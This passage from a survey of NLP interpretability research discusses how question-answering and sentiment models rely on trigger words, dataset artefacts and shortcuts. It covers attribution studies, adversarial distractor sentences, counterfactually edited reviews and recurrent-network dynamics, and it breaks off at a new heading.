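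In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues applied integrated gradients to three complete question-answering systems. The group included two of the method's inventors. The first system answers questions about photographs. A multi-layer LSTM reads the question, its states direct attention to parts of the image, and the system chooses one of 3,000 common answers. It got 61.1% of the validation questions right.

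For "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the system correctly answered "very". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The system still answered "very" when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking. This failure to change an answer when the question's meaning changes is called overstability.

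To find out which words mattered across the dataset, Mudrakarta and colleagues counted how often each word was among the top-scoring words of a question. "Color" came first, followed by "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". They then deleted every word from the questions except the first few on this list and measured the accuracy again. When they kept only "color", which left questions without that word empty, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy.

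The photographs contributed more to that result than the word did. With every question empty, the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy, so it answered about 27% of the questions correctly from the image alone. The word "color" added a few points. The researchers suspect that the network uses the generic words to determine what type of answer to give, then chooses among the few answers of that type that suit the image.

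In another test, replacing the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "copyrights" or "tweet" left the answer unchanged for 75.6% of the questions the system had originally answered correctly.

### When filler words change the answer

If the network depends on a few generic words, adding those words to questions should lower its accuracy. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote phrases that contain high-scoring words but add nothing to a question, such as "in not many words", and attached them to every question. As a control, they used phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me" and "please answer". The table shows the accuracy for each group of phrases, counting a question as correct only if the system answers it correctly with every phrase in the group.

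| System | Original questions | With high-scoring filler | With control filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The controls matter because any odd phrase might lower a network's accuracy. For questions about photographs, the control phrases lowered accuracy by 14 points and the high-scoring filler lowered it by 42, so the attributions had identified words with a real effect on the answers. For questions about tables, there were more attack phrases than control phrases, which gave the system more chances to fail, but just two of the attack phrases were enough to reduce its accuracy to 5.6%.

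These results complicate the idea of overstability, because the photograph system was too stable with some words and too sensitive to others. It often gave the same answer when the subject changed, which should have mattered, but changed its answer because of "in not many words", which should not have mattered.

The table system, Neural Programmer, shows more clearly how a trigger word produces an answer. It chooses a short sequence of operations, such as taking the first row or the largest value, and the columns to apply them to. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it dropped the last row of the table and took the first remaining row. The word "gold" triggered the choice of the first row, which was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. The system's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23% on a version of the dataset with altered tables.

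Some of the model's choices did not depend on the question. About 37% of its operations were the same ones it chose for the same table with an empty question. For medal tables, these defaults included dropping the last row, probably because such tables often end with a total, but this removes a country when the table has no total.

Small words could also be triggers. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" led the system to choose an operation called "next", and without "at" it gave a wrong answer. Deleting such words from all questions reduced the system's accuracy to 28.5%. This is a practical weakness because people often omit them when typing a search.

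### Misleading sentences

When the source is a passage of text, researchers can test a system by adding a sentence that resembles an answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, who introduced the term overstability, did this with SQuAD. This dataset has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a string of words from the paragraph. Their method works like this:

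1. Change the meaning of the question by swapping in antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the correct answer.

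The sentence goes at the end of the paragraph, and the original answer remains correct. The table shows the average F1 score of 16 systems, several of them built on LSTMs, and the score of a group of people. F1 measures the word overlap between a given answer and the correct one.

| Paragraph | 16 systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One added sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
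| The most damaging of up to five sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row, which adds one random sentence, is the fairest comparison. People lost about 3 points and the systems lost almost 29. Choosing the most damaging of several sentences also picks up ordinary mistakes by people, because each extra attempt is another chance to make one.

Jia and Liang found that when one of their four main systems went from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. When people went wrong, they did so 27.3% of the time. One of the four systems was more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence if the question shared an exact string of words with the original paragraph. A string of four matching words occurred in 41.5% of its successes and 21% of its failures. These results are consistent with a system that looks for the sentence most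 similar to the question without checking each detail.

Attributions help predict which added sentences will mislead a model. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 attempts to mislead a newer SQuAD system. The attempts failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question, and 40% of the time otherwise. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", a sentence that called Jeff Dean the mayor of Bracco did not mislead the system. A sentence that called him the mayor of Melfi did, which shows that the system checked for "Melfi" but not for "Count".

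Training on misleading sentences helps less than it first appears to. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs containing such sentences, and its score on them rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names as answers.

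### Questions cut to a word or two

In *How much should you ask?*, Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) took questions that a SQuAD system answered correctly and scored their words with LIME. They removed the words one at a time, starting with the lowest score, to find the shortest version that still gave the right answer. For "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?", the word "type" alone still produced "sedimentary". Of the questions, 32% shrank to one word, while 10% needed seven or more. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as right if it shared even one word with the correct one.

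Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, applied a stricter version, called input reduction, to the same system. The system takes both the paragraph and the question as input and processes the paragraph with a bidirectional LSTM. At each step, a program removes a word from the question if doing so barely lowers the probability of the system's answer. It stops when any further removal would change the answer in any way. The program tries several orders of removal to find the shortest question.

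The reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. Reducing "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did" raised the system's confidence in the correct answer from 0.78 to 0.91. The researchers then gave people 200 of the reduced questions, along with the paragraphs. These people had an F1 score of 31.72, compared with 80.58 for a group who saw the full questions. When people chose between a reduced question and one cut at random to the same length, they preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

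In another example, a paragraph says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question asks where the Broncos practised. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, so it was the first word removed, and the system still answered "Stanford University" with about the same confidence. Without that word, a person couldn't know which team the question was about. A useful follow-up would be to ask the system where the Panthers practised. If it still answered "Stanford University", its correct answer about the Broncos was luck.

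The search keeps whatever words preserve the answer, and a word's importance changes as others are removed. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. So "did" was not necessarily the most important word in the question about Tesla. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. The system's training data contained no meaningless questions, so it never learned to give them low confidence.

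They tested this explanation by training the system further, rewarding it for spreading its probability more evenly when it received a reduced question. Its F1 on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The average length of reduced questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's F1 on them rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", which makes sense. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such effect. So at least some of the strange behaviour was due to the system's confidence, and could change with little gain in accuracy.

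### How much of the question each dataset needs

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained the transformer BERT separately on five datasets. They tested each version with only the first half of each question, only the first word, or no question at all, so the cuts did not depend on any importance score. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Full question | No question | First word | First half |
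|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the model seems to do better with an empty question than with half of one. This is because all five datasets, as Sen and Saffari used them, include questions that the passage cannot answer, and the correct response to these is to give no answer. If half of the questions in a test were unanswerable, a model that always declined to answer would score 50. With empty questions, the SQuAD model did much better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, which accounts for most of its score of 49.5. The scores for empty questions therefore don't measure the share of answers that a model found without a question.

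The column for the first word is more informative, especially for Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. The score there is 50.3, about two thirds of the score with full questions. The first word indicates the type of answer, which explains part of this score. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that returned the first person named in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0, but only 11.3 on NewsQA, where the articles are long and contain many more names.

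They also negated the questions, for example by changing "was" to "wasn't". On four datasets, the models mostly kept giving the original answer. The SQuAD model almost never did, but it may not have understood negation. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, so the model could have learned to give no answer whenever it saw one of these words. This pattern in the data is a dataset artefact, meaning that it comes from how people wrote the questions.

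### The model, the dataset or the question?

Some shortened questions can still be answered because they keep enough information. "Type of rock Grand Canyon" would be a good search query, and even "type" may be enough if the paragraph mentions only one type of anything. Basaj and colleagues think this is common in SQuAD because its paragraphs are short and cover a single topic. But this can't explain most of the results of input reduction, because people given the same words and the same paragraph usually failed. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who hadn't learned from tens of thousands of SQuAD questions what the question writers tend to ask. Still, a model that does better for that reason is using knowledge of the dataset rather than the meaning of the question.

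The datasets also help explain why models rely on single question words. If a paragraph contains only one date, a system can answer a "when" question correctly without reading past "when", and training will never penalise it. Similarly, if a photograph has one dominant colour, the word "color" is enough for a system to answer the question. High accuracy on such examples doesn't show whether the system can use the rest of the question.

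With a misleading sentence added, the paragraphs still contained all the information the systems needed, and people could still find the answer, but the systems often chose a statement about the wrong person, company or year. They failed to check whether the details matched, so in at least this narrow sense they lacked understanding. The dataset is also a likely cause, since ordinary SQuAD paragraphs seldom contain a near-copy of the question with one detail changed. But the retraining experiment suggests that adding such examples won't fix the model if they are all constructed the same way.

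Testing on a second dataset may not reveal the problem either, because a model that uses a shortcut will do well on both datasets if the same shortcut works on both. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested widely downloaded SQuAD models and some of their own for reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they compared a model's accuracy on questions the shortcut can solve with its accuracy on the rest. All the models relied on these shortcuts to some degree, and models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD.

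### Language models in 2025 and 2026

The models in those experiments were trained on one question-answering dataset at a time. A general language model usually answers questions without such training, so it is less likely to learn patterns specific to one dataset. It can still be overstable, as GPT-4o mini appeared to be when it gave wrong answers to Kang and colleagues' altered trolley problem.

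Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted words from the inputs of eight language models. Their main task was inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared MNLI, an older dataset known for giving away the answer through words such as "not" in the second sentence, with ANLI, whose authors tried to write examples that would fool strong models. If $s$ is the score on full sentences, $s'$ the score after deletion and $c$ the score from guessing, the share of performance a model keeps is

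$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s' - c}{s - c}$$

If guessing would get a third of the answers right, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps about 65% of its accuracy above chance. The table shows the results after all nouns are deleted for six of the language models and for RoBERTa, an older transformer trained on the task.

| Model | Kept on MNLI | Kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
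| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

Six of the seven models kept considerably more on MNLI than on ANLI. RoBERTa's two figures come from different versions of the model, with the larger one used for ANLI. But each language model is the same in both columns, so most of the difference must come from the datasets. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may change what a model relies on, but this is one model tested on 400 items per task. Its figures are also not corrected for the tendency to give almost every item the same label once the nouns are removed. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this correction raised the share kept on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

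To rule out the possibility that the models had remembered MNLI from their training data, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used new items based mostly on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided the best-known word patterns that give away its answers. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the items in MNLI's style. When they instead removed the small words that carry those patterns, the advantage reversed. So current models still use such cues when a dataset contains them, even in sentences they can't have seen.

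Prior knowledge makes it harder to tell which word patterns question-answering models rely on. The models also did well on damaged questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset without the cues that give away answers in MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to knowledge, because a model can answer many of the questions without reading the accompanying text. The same would be true of WikiMovies. A current language model hardly needs the article to answer who wrote *Blade Runner*, so we would learn little from its answer about whether it uses "written by". We would need articles about invented films to test that.

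## Do sentiment patterns reflect meaning or accidents of the dataset?

Like the film patterns, the sentiment phrases may reflect either meaning or accidents of one dataset. Murdoch and Szlam print 46 phrases from their Yelp and Treebank networks. We can sort most of these phrases by how much a reader must know about the text to recognise them as praise or criticism.

| Kind of phrase | From Yelp | From the Treebank |
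|---|---|---|
| Evaluative in almost any text | "not worth the money", "horrible horrible horrible" | "poorly executed", "plain bad", "deeply satisfying" |
| Evaluative in one domain | "won't be back", "will definitely be coming back" | "never catches fire", "surprisingly funny" |
| Topical | None | "fart jokes", "the whole family" |

The sentiment of some phrases depends on the kind of text. "Won't be back" is negative in a restaurant review, but in an email from a colleague it may only mean that she has left for the day. "Never catches fire" is criticism in a film review but praise in a phone review. A network that relies on such phrases has learned how people review restaurants or films. The same patterns would appear in another collection of restaurant reviews, so they aren't accidents of one dataset, but they won't carry over to other kinds of text.

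Topical phrases are harder to interpret because they name something in the film without openly judging it. Critics may usually mention fart jokes as a complaint, so the phrase implies a judgement. Or films with fart jokes may be worse on average, so the phrase predicts a bad review even when the critic is complaining about something else. Or the Treebank may have only two or three sentences with the phrase, which happen to be negative. A high score is consistent with all three explanations. "The whole family" may be a remnant of "fun for the whole family", in which "fun" is the word of praise.

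Some phrases, such as "derivative horror film", combine a criticism ("derivative") with the name of a genre ("horror"). Since the phrase passed the search's 1.1 threshold, "horror" must have scored above neutral at least once. We can't tell whether the network treated the genre itself as negative or gave "horror" credit that belonged to "derivative".

The Treebank's phrase ratings are a partial check on whether a pattern reflects meaning. If the raters marked "fart jokes" as negative, the phrase probably implies a judgement to most readers. Murdoch and Szlam don't compare their patterns with these ratings, and doing so would show only how readers judge the phrases. Finding out what a network uses requires changing the text and seeing how the network's output changes.

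### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label became correct, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers drew 2,500 reviews from the IMDb collection of 50,000, after excluding the longest fifth, and had two workers edit each one. They inspected every edited review, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version per original. This left 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

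Some edits were tiny. One worker changed a rating of 3 stars out of 10 to 8 and turned one of the "worst" scenes in a sports film into one of the "wildest". Another wrote that the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic" where the original said it was fantastic. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by 25.5% on average. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse a review's sentiment, and the unchanged words may still be relevant.

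The table gives the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM and of BERT, in percent, on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | LSTM, original | LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
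| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The LSTM trained on 1,700 originals labeled 55.7% of the edited reviews correctly, which shows that it responded to many of the edits. If it had used only words that the editors left alone, it would have given both versions of a review the same label and been right on 20.7% of the edited reviews. But its accuracies on the original and edited reviews imply that it got both versions right in between 35% and 56% of the pairs. After training on both kinds of review, it got both versions right in at least 73.5%.

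This improvement probably comes from the pairs cancelling out accidental correlations. For example, if "romantic" occurs in 60 positive and 40 negative originals and no editor changes it, the edited versions contain it in 40 positive and 60 negative reviews. Across the combined set, it then occurs 100 times with each label, so it doesn't help predict sentiment. "Great" keeps its predictive value because editors tend to remove it when they make a review negative. The size of the training set doesn't explain the improvement, because training on 3,400 original reviews raised accuracy on edited reviews only to 59.6%.

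Kaushik and colleagues saw this happen in a linear model. Trained on either set alone, it gave large positive weights to words such as "romantic" and "life" and large negative weights to words such as "horror" and "script". These words stopped predicting sentiment when the sets were combined. The paper explains that people never edited such words because the words have no bearing on sentiment. That can't be true of "even", which is on the list of supposedly irrelevant words but is also among the words that editors inserted and removed most often.

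To test how much a network can learn from the accidental part, the researchers deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained on the remaining text, which would fit either label. The LSTM got 60.2% of intact test reviews right, so that text carried a real but modest signal. BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing.

The drop from 79.3% to 55.7% probably overstates the LSTM's reliance on accidents of the dataset, since edited reviews can also be harder to read. Some workers kept the praise and made it sarcastic by adding quotation marks and "who are they kidding?". The training set was also small. The LSTM reached 68.0% on edited reviews when it was trained on 19,000 originals, and Murdoch and Szlam's Yelp network was trained on 560,000 reviews.

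BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so part of the 92.0% may come from learning the editors' writing habits. Results on text the editors did not edit are more convincing. Training on the mixture instead of 3,400 originals raised the LSTM's accuracy from 78.0% to 86.2% on Yelp reviews and from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews. We would expect this if the mixture had made the network rely less on film topics and more on phrases that express a judgment in any kind of review.

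### Should any single word predict the label?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that a dataset meant to test understanding should make it impossible to judge sentiment from a single word. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and would not judge a review from that word alone. For every word, exactly half of the texts that contain it should therefore be positive. The paper calls problems with this property competency problems and treats any deviation as a spurious correlation, even for a word like "great".

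The word "amazing" appears mostly in good reviews, and Gardner and colleagues agree that someone who only wants an accurate classifier should exploit this correlation. But they argue that it reflects how often people choose the word, and that a system can learn it without learning how "amazing" combines with the words around it.

They model the bias as a writer who discards some texts. Whenever a text contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer throws it away with probability $r$ and starts again. The share of positive texts among those with "amazing" is then

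$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The share is one half when $r = 0$ and 65% when $r = 0.46$. Collecting more texts from the same writer will only make the 65% figure more certain.

To test whether a word deviates from one half by more than chance, they use a z-statistic, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share and $n$ the number of occurrences:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / n}}$$

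For a word in 100 reviews, 65 of them positive, the denominator is 0.05 and $z = 0.15/0.05 = 3$. That would be strong evidence of bias if the word had been chosen in advance, but a dataset contains thousands of words. Among 28,000 unbiased words, about 38 would reach 3 by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this, which raises the threshold to about 5 for a vocabulary of that size. If the word occurred in 400 reviews with the same 65% share, $z$ would be 6 and the word would count as an artefact. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable artefacts even if people's habits stay the same.

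The statistic would also keep rare phrases off the top of a list, where Murdoch and Szlam's average can put them. "Soggy samosa", which occurs in one negative review, gets a $z$ of only 1 for "negative". But $z$ describes only the data, not the network, so Gardner and colleagues separately tested for an effect on models by feeding single words to transformers trained on natural language inference. On the larger of two datasets, the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a class raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. They concede that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how a model treats the word in context.

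Gardner and colleagues also checked a different set of edited IMDb reviews and found no apparent reduction in word artefacts. This result is compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' findings. Every edit in this set reversed the label, so if "horror" appears more often in negative originals and the editors leave it alone, it appears more often in positive edited versions by the same amount. The correlation disappears only when a dataset includes both versions. Gardner and colleagues also prove that edited texts alone are free of such correlations if the edits reverse the label half of the time, though the proof relies on strong assumptions that the researchers admit no human editor could meet. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits often left the answer unchanged, almost no word in the edited questions showed a significant bias.

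### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) addresses this question with an invented language whose sentences all have the form "the pizza is delicious". The sentiment depends on the verb, which may be negated, and the adjective, but not on the food.

Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that 65 of 100 sentences containing "pizza" are positive. "Pizza" then has a $z$ of 3, the same as "delicious" would have if 65 of 100 sentences containing it were positive. Changing "delicious" to "greasy" changes the sentiment of a sentence, while changing "pizza" to "sushi" does not, but $z$ doesn't reflect this difference.

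It can also miss words that matter. Imagine that people negate exactly half of their judgements:

| | Positive sentences | Negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them | "is great" | "is disappointing" |
| The other half | "isn't disappointing" | "isn't great" |

Each word now occurs equally often with both labels, so none of them is an artefact by Gardner and colleagues' definition, but changing any one of them still reverses the sentiment. Real language is much less balanced, so Eisenstein expects almost every word to correlate with the label. Someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a problem. As a guide, Eisenstein suggests that word frequencies change between domains much more readily than meanings do. For example, a new group of reviewers may prefer sushi, but they will probably still use "amazing" as praise.

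Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this distinction into two probabilities. For a word and a label $y$,

$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{label changes if we replace the word} \mid \text{word present, label } y)$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ if we add the word} \mid \text{word absent, label not } y)$$

The label here is the correct one, not the model's output, and the replacement is a random word that fits the context. In "not worth the money", replacing "not" with "well" makes the phrase positive, so "not" has high necessity for the negative label. Its sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to a glowing review rarely makes the review negative. For a name such as "Titanic", necessity and sufficiency are both normally zero, except when a reviewer uses the name to make a judgement, such as by putting a film on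 a level with *Titanic*.

The three views differ on how to treat an actor's name and the word "not". Suppose the name occurs in 400 reviews, 260 of them positive, and "not" in 10,000, of which 6,000 are negative. Their $z$ values are 6 and 20. Gardner and colleagues would call both artefacts and want a test set that balances them. Eisenstein would remove only the actor's name, because the sentiment of a review should not depend on who is in the film, and would consider the correlation of "not" ordinary language. Joshi and colleagues add that the network itself should ignore the name but has to use "not", and makes a mistake only if it treats "not" as enough to make a review negative.

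The two words therefore need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. Swapping one actor for another is an invariance test, and the edited IMDb reviews provide a sensitivity test.

Testing whether a network over-relies on "not" is harder, because the test needs positive reviews that contain the word, and these bring other difficulties such as double negation. Joshi and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested whether a transformer trained on natural language inference relied on word overlap between two sentences. It got 56.2% right on one set of sentence pairs with high overlap but no entailment, and 93.6% on another. The set with the lower score contained constructions that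 were rare in training, so that score doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone. Sarcasm in the edited reviews causes a similar problem.

They also trained small LSTMs on artificial sequences of ten symbols, where the label depended on whether the first two symbols matched. In one task a marker symbol had no effect, and in the other its presence reversed the label. As the researchers reduced the marker's correlation with the label to zero, the irrelevant marker became harder to detect in the network's internal state, while the marker that reversed the label stayed easy to detect. A network trained on perfectly balanced reviews should therefore still represent "not", so its presence in a network isn't a fault.

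Necessity is more useful than correlation for sorting Murdoch and Szlam's list. We can ask, for example, whether changing "fart jokes" to "card tricks" would alter what a reader takes the critic to think. It probably would in a sentence complaining that a comedy relies on fart jokes, but it would not in one about a charming film whose hero writes them. The phrase therefore has no fixed place in the table, and any verdict on it is an average over the sentences where it appears.

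### A running tally in the network's memory

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examines how trained networks combine words. It covers LSTMs and three other recurrent designs on Yelp, IMDb and the Treebank.

At each word, an LSTM's hidden state is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the state has numbers. In a trained Yelp network, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these points. To see how the network behaves when it reads nothing informative, the researchers searched for fixed points, which are states that stay almost the same when the input is zero:

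$$h^* \approx F(h^*, 0)$$

Here $F$ is one update of the network. They found about 500 fixed points for each network, arranged along a line that runs from a negative classification at one end to a positive one at the other. "Amazing" pushes the state towards the positive end, "horrible" pushes it towards the negative end, and neutral words leave it roughly where it was. The state's position on the line is therefore a running tally of sentiment.

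A tally is only useful if it lasts until the end of the review. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, in which a push in a given direction shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each word. The time constant, in words, is

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

and a share $e^{-k/\tau}$ of the push is left after $k$ words. Along the line, $\tau$ was around 1,000, so after 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, about 84% remains. The next two directions had time constants of about 100, which leaves 17%. Nearly everything else faded sooner.

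Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that in nearly all cases the network's key activity is counting positive and negative words. On its own, counting ignores word order and places no restriction on which words count. If "horror" leans negative in the training data, it can shift the tally just as "awful" does. The researchers picked their positive and negative words by the weights of a word-counting model, and those weights would reflect such accidents of the dataset.

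Accuracy figures support this modest description. On Yelp, the LSTM got 95.05% right and a word-counting model got 93.37%. On IMDb, the word-counting model scored higher than every recurrent network, with 88.53% compared with 86.93% for the LSTM. However, the linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step, and these errors built up until a fully linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the real one.

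The same mechanism extends to more than two classes. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes it as common in text classification. For a network with $N$ classes, the tally lies in a shape with $N - 1$ dimensions, so the line for two classes becomes a triangle for three.

### What "not" does to the words after it

In a follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for what a tally of words leaves out. Their best Yelp network, a gated recurrent unit (a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates), classified 95.84% of reviews correctly. When they shuffled the words of each review, its accuracy fell by about 4 points, to near the level of word counting, so most of its accuracy came from which words were present and the remaining few points came from their order.

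They first trained networks on a toy language with words worth −2 to 2, an "extremely" that doubled the next word, and a "not" that reversed the next four. Sentiment words moved the state along the line, as before. Modifiers pushed it sideways off the line, and while it was there, the next word had a different effect. For example, "good" lowered the tally after "not". The state stayed off the line for exactly as many words as the modifier was meant to affect.

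To find modifiers in real reviews, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the words that followed. Words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had the largest effects. "Zero" and "five" also had large effects, presumably because they change the meaning of "stars", as did some less obvious words, including "poisoning". After "not" or "extremely", the network's state drifted back to the line over 5 to 10 words.

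Two sideways directions captured 96.2% of the variation among modifiers. Their effects were similar but faded at different speeds, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. In "not worth the money", "money" comes three words after "not", so about half of the slower shift and a third of the faster one would remain. When the researchers removed these directions from the state at every word, the network could no longer handle context but still kept its tally. This is causal evidence that the network uses these directions to handle context.

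They then built the mechanism into a word-counting model. Every word keeps its usual weight, and after a modifier it receives an additional weight that fades with distance. In simplified form, the score of a review is

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_t \Big( \beta(w_t) + \sum_{p=1}^{3} m_p(t)\, \beta_p(w_t) \Big)$$

where $b$ is a constant, $\beta(w_t)$ is the ordinary weight of word $w_t$, the $\beta_p(w_t)$ are its additional weights, and $m_p(t)$ is what remains at that point of the shifts caused by earlier modifiers. With 400 modifiers, and extra adjustments for the beginning and end of a review, the model reached 95.63%. Plain word counting reached 93.57% in this study, so the additions recovered about 90% of the network's advantage.

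This is good evidence that the network does more than match fixed phrases. The shift caused by "not" acts on whatever word follows, so the network can respond to combinations it never saw in training if it has learned the separate words. The negation scores from contextual decomposition suggest the same thing. "Not worth the money" may be on Murdoch and Szlam's list because this mechanism commonly produces it, not because the network stored it as a unit.

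The formula handles grammar crudely, though, because the shift depends on distance from "not". In "I'm not kidding, great food", "great" comes two words after "not" and would still receive much of the shift, even though "not" doesn't negate it. The recurrent network could handle such cases better than the formula, but a model this simple performs nearly as well, so predicting sentiment in Yelp reviews evidently doesn't require much more.

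A word's position also affects its weight. The network started each review in a state much like the one that "extremely" produces, so it gave extra weight to the opening words. It also emphasised the final words, whose effect on the output had not yet settled. When 50 blank tokens were added to the end of each test review, the emphasis on the final words disappeared and the network classified about 20 fewer reviews correctly. The effect is small, but it would favour phrases like "won't be back" if reviewers tend to close with them.

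### Larger and newer models

BERT was much less sensitive than the LSTM to accidental patterns in the 1,700 film reviews. Trained on the original reviews alone, it must have labelled both the original and the edited version correctly in at least 69.6% of pairs. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's earlier training on a large body of other text helped, since the accidental patterns may not have held there. A model trained on thousands of neutral uses of "horror" may be less likely to treat the word as a sign of a negative review.

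Current language models can label a review from an instruction, without training on labelled reviews. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues expected this to let models avoid dataset bias, and expected broad training to give them better representations of unusual negations. Later evidence only partly supports them, since current models still used familiar cue words in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments. Pre-training can also introduce its own associations. For example, a model pre-trained on many film reviews may well have learned which actors tend to appear in praised films.

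The state-space analysis doesn't transfer directly to transformers. It needs a fixed-size memory, which a transformer lacks, so a transformer has no single state that could return to a line. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left the study of networks with attention to future work. One could search the recurrent layers of a hybrid such as Qwen3.5 for a running tally of sentiment, although the attention layers might carry part of the sentiment separately.

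Invariance and sensitivity tests are easier to apply because they require only the model's output. To test an actor's name, we could put twenty different names into the same review and see whether the predicted sentiment changes. For "fart jokes", we would also have to ask people whether replacing the phrase should change the sentiment.

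## Do extracted patterns help people understand or correct a model?

A list of the phrases a sentiment network relies on could help someone predict how the network will label a new review, choose the better of two networks, or find and remove a fault. A list that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. For example, a person may notice that a network wrongly relies on an actor's name but still be unable to predict its label for a review that contains the name and 30 other words. Murdoch and Szlam did not test their lists on people, so the evidence comes from studies of related explanations.

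### Predicting the output

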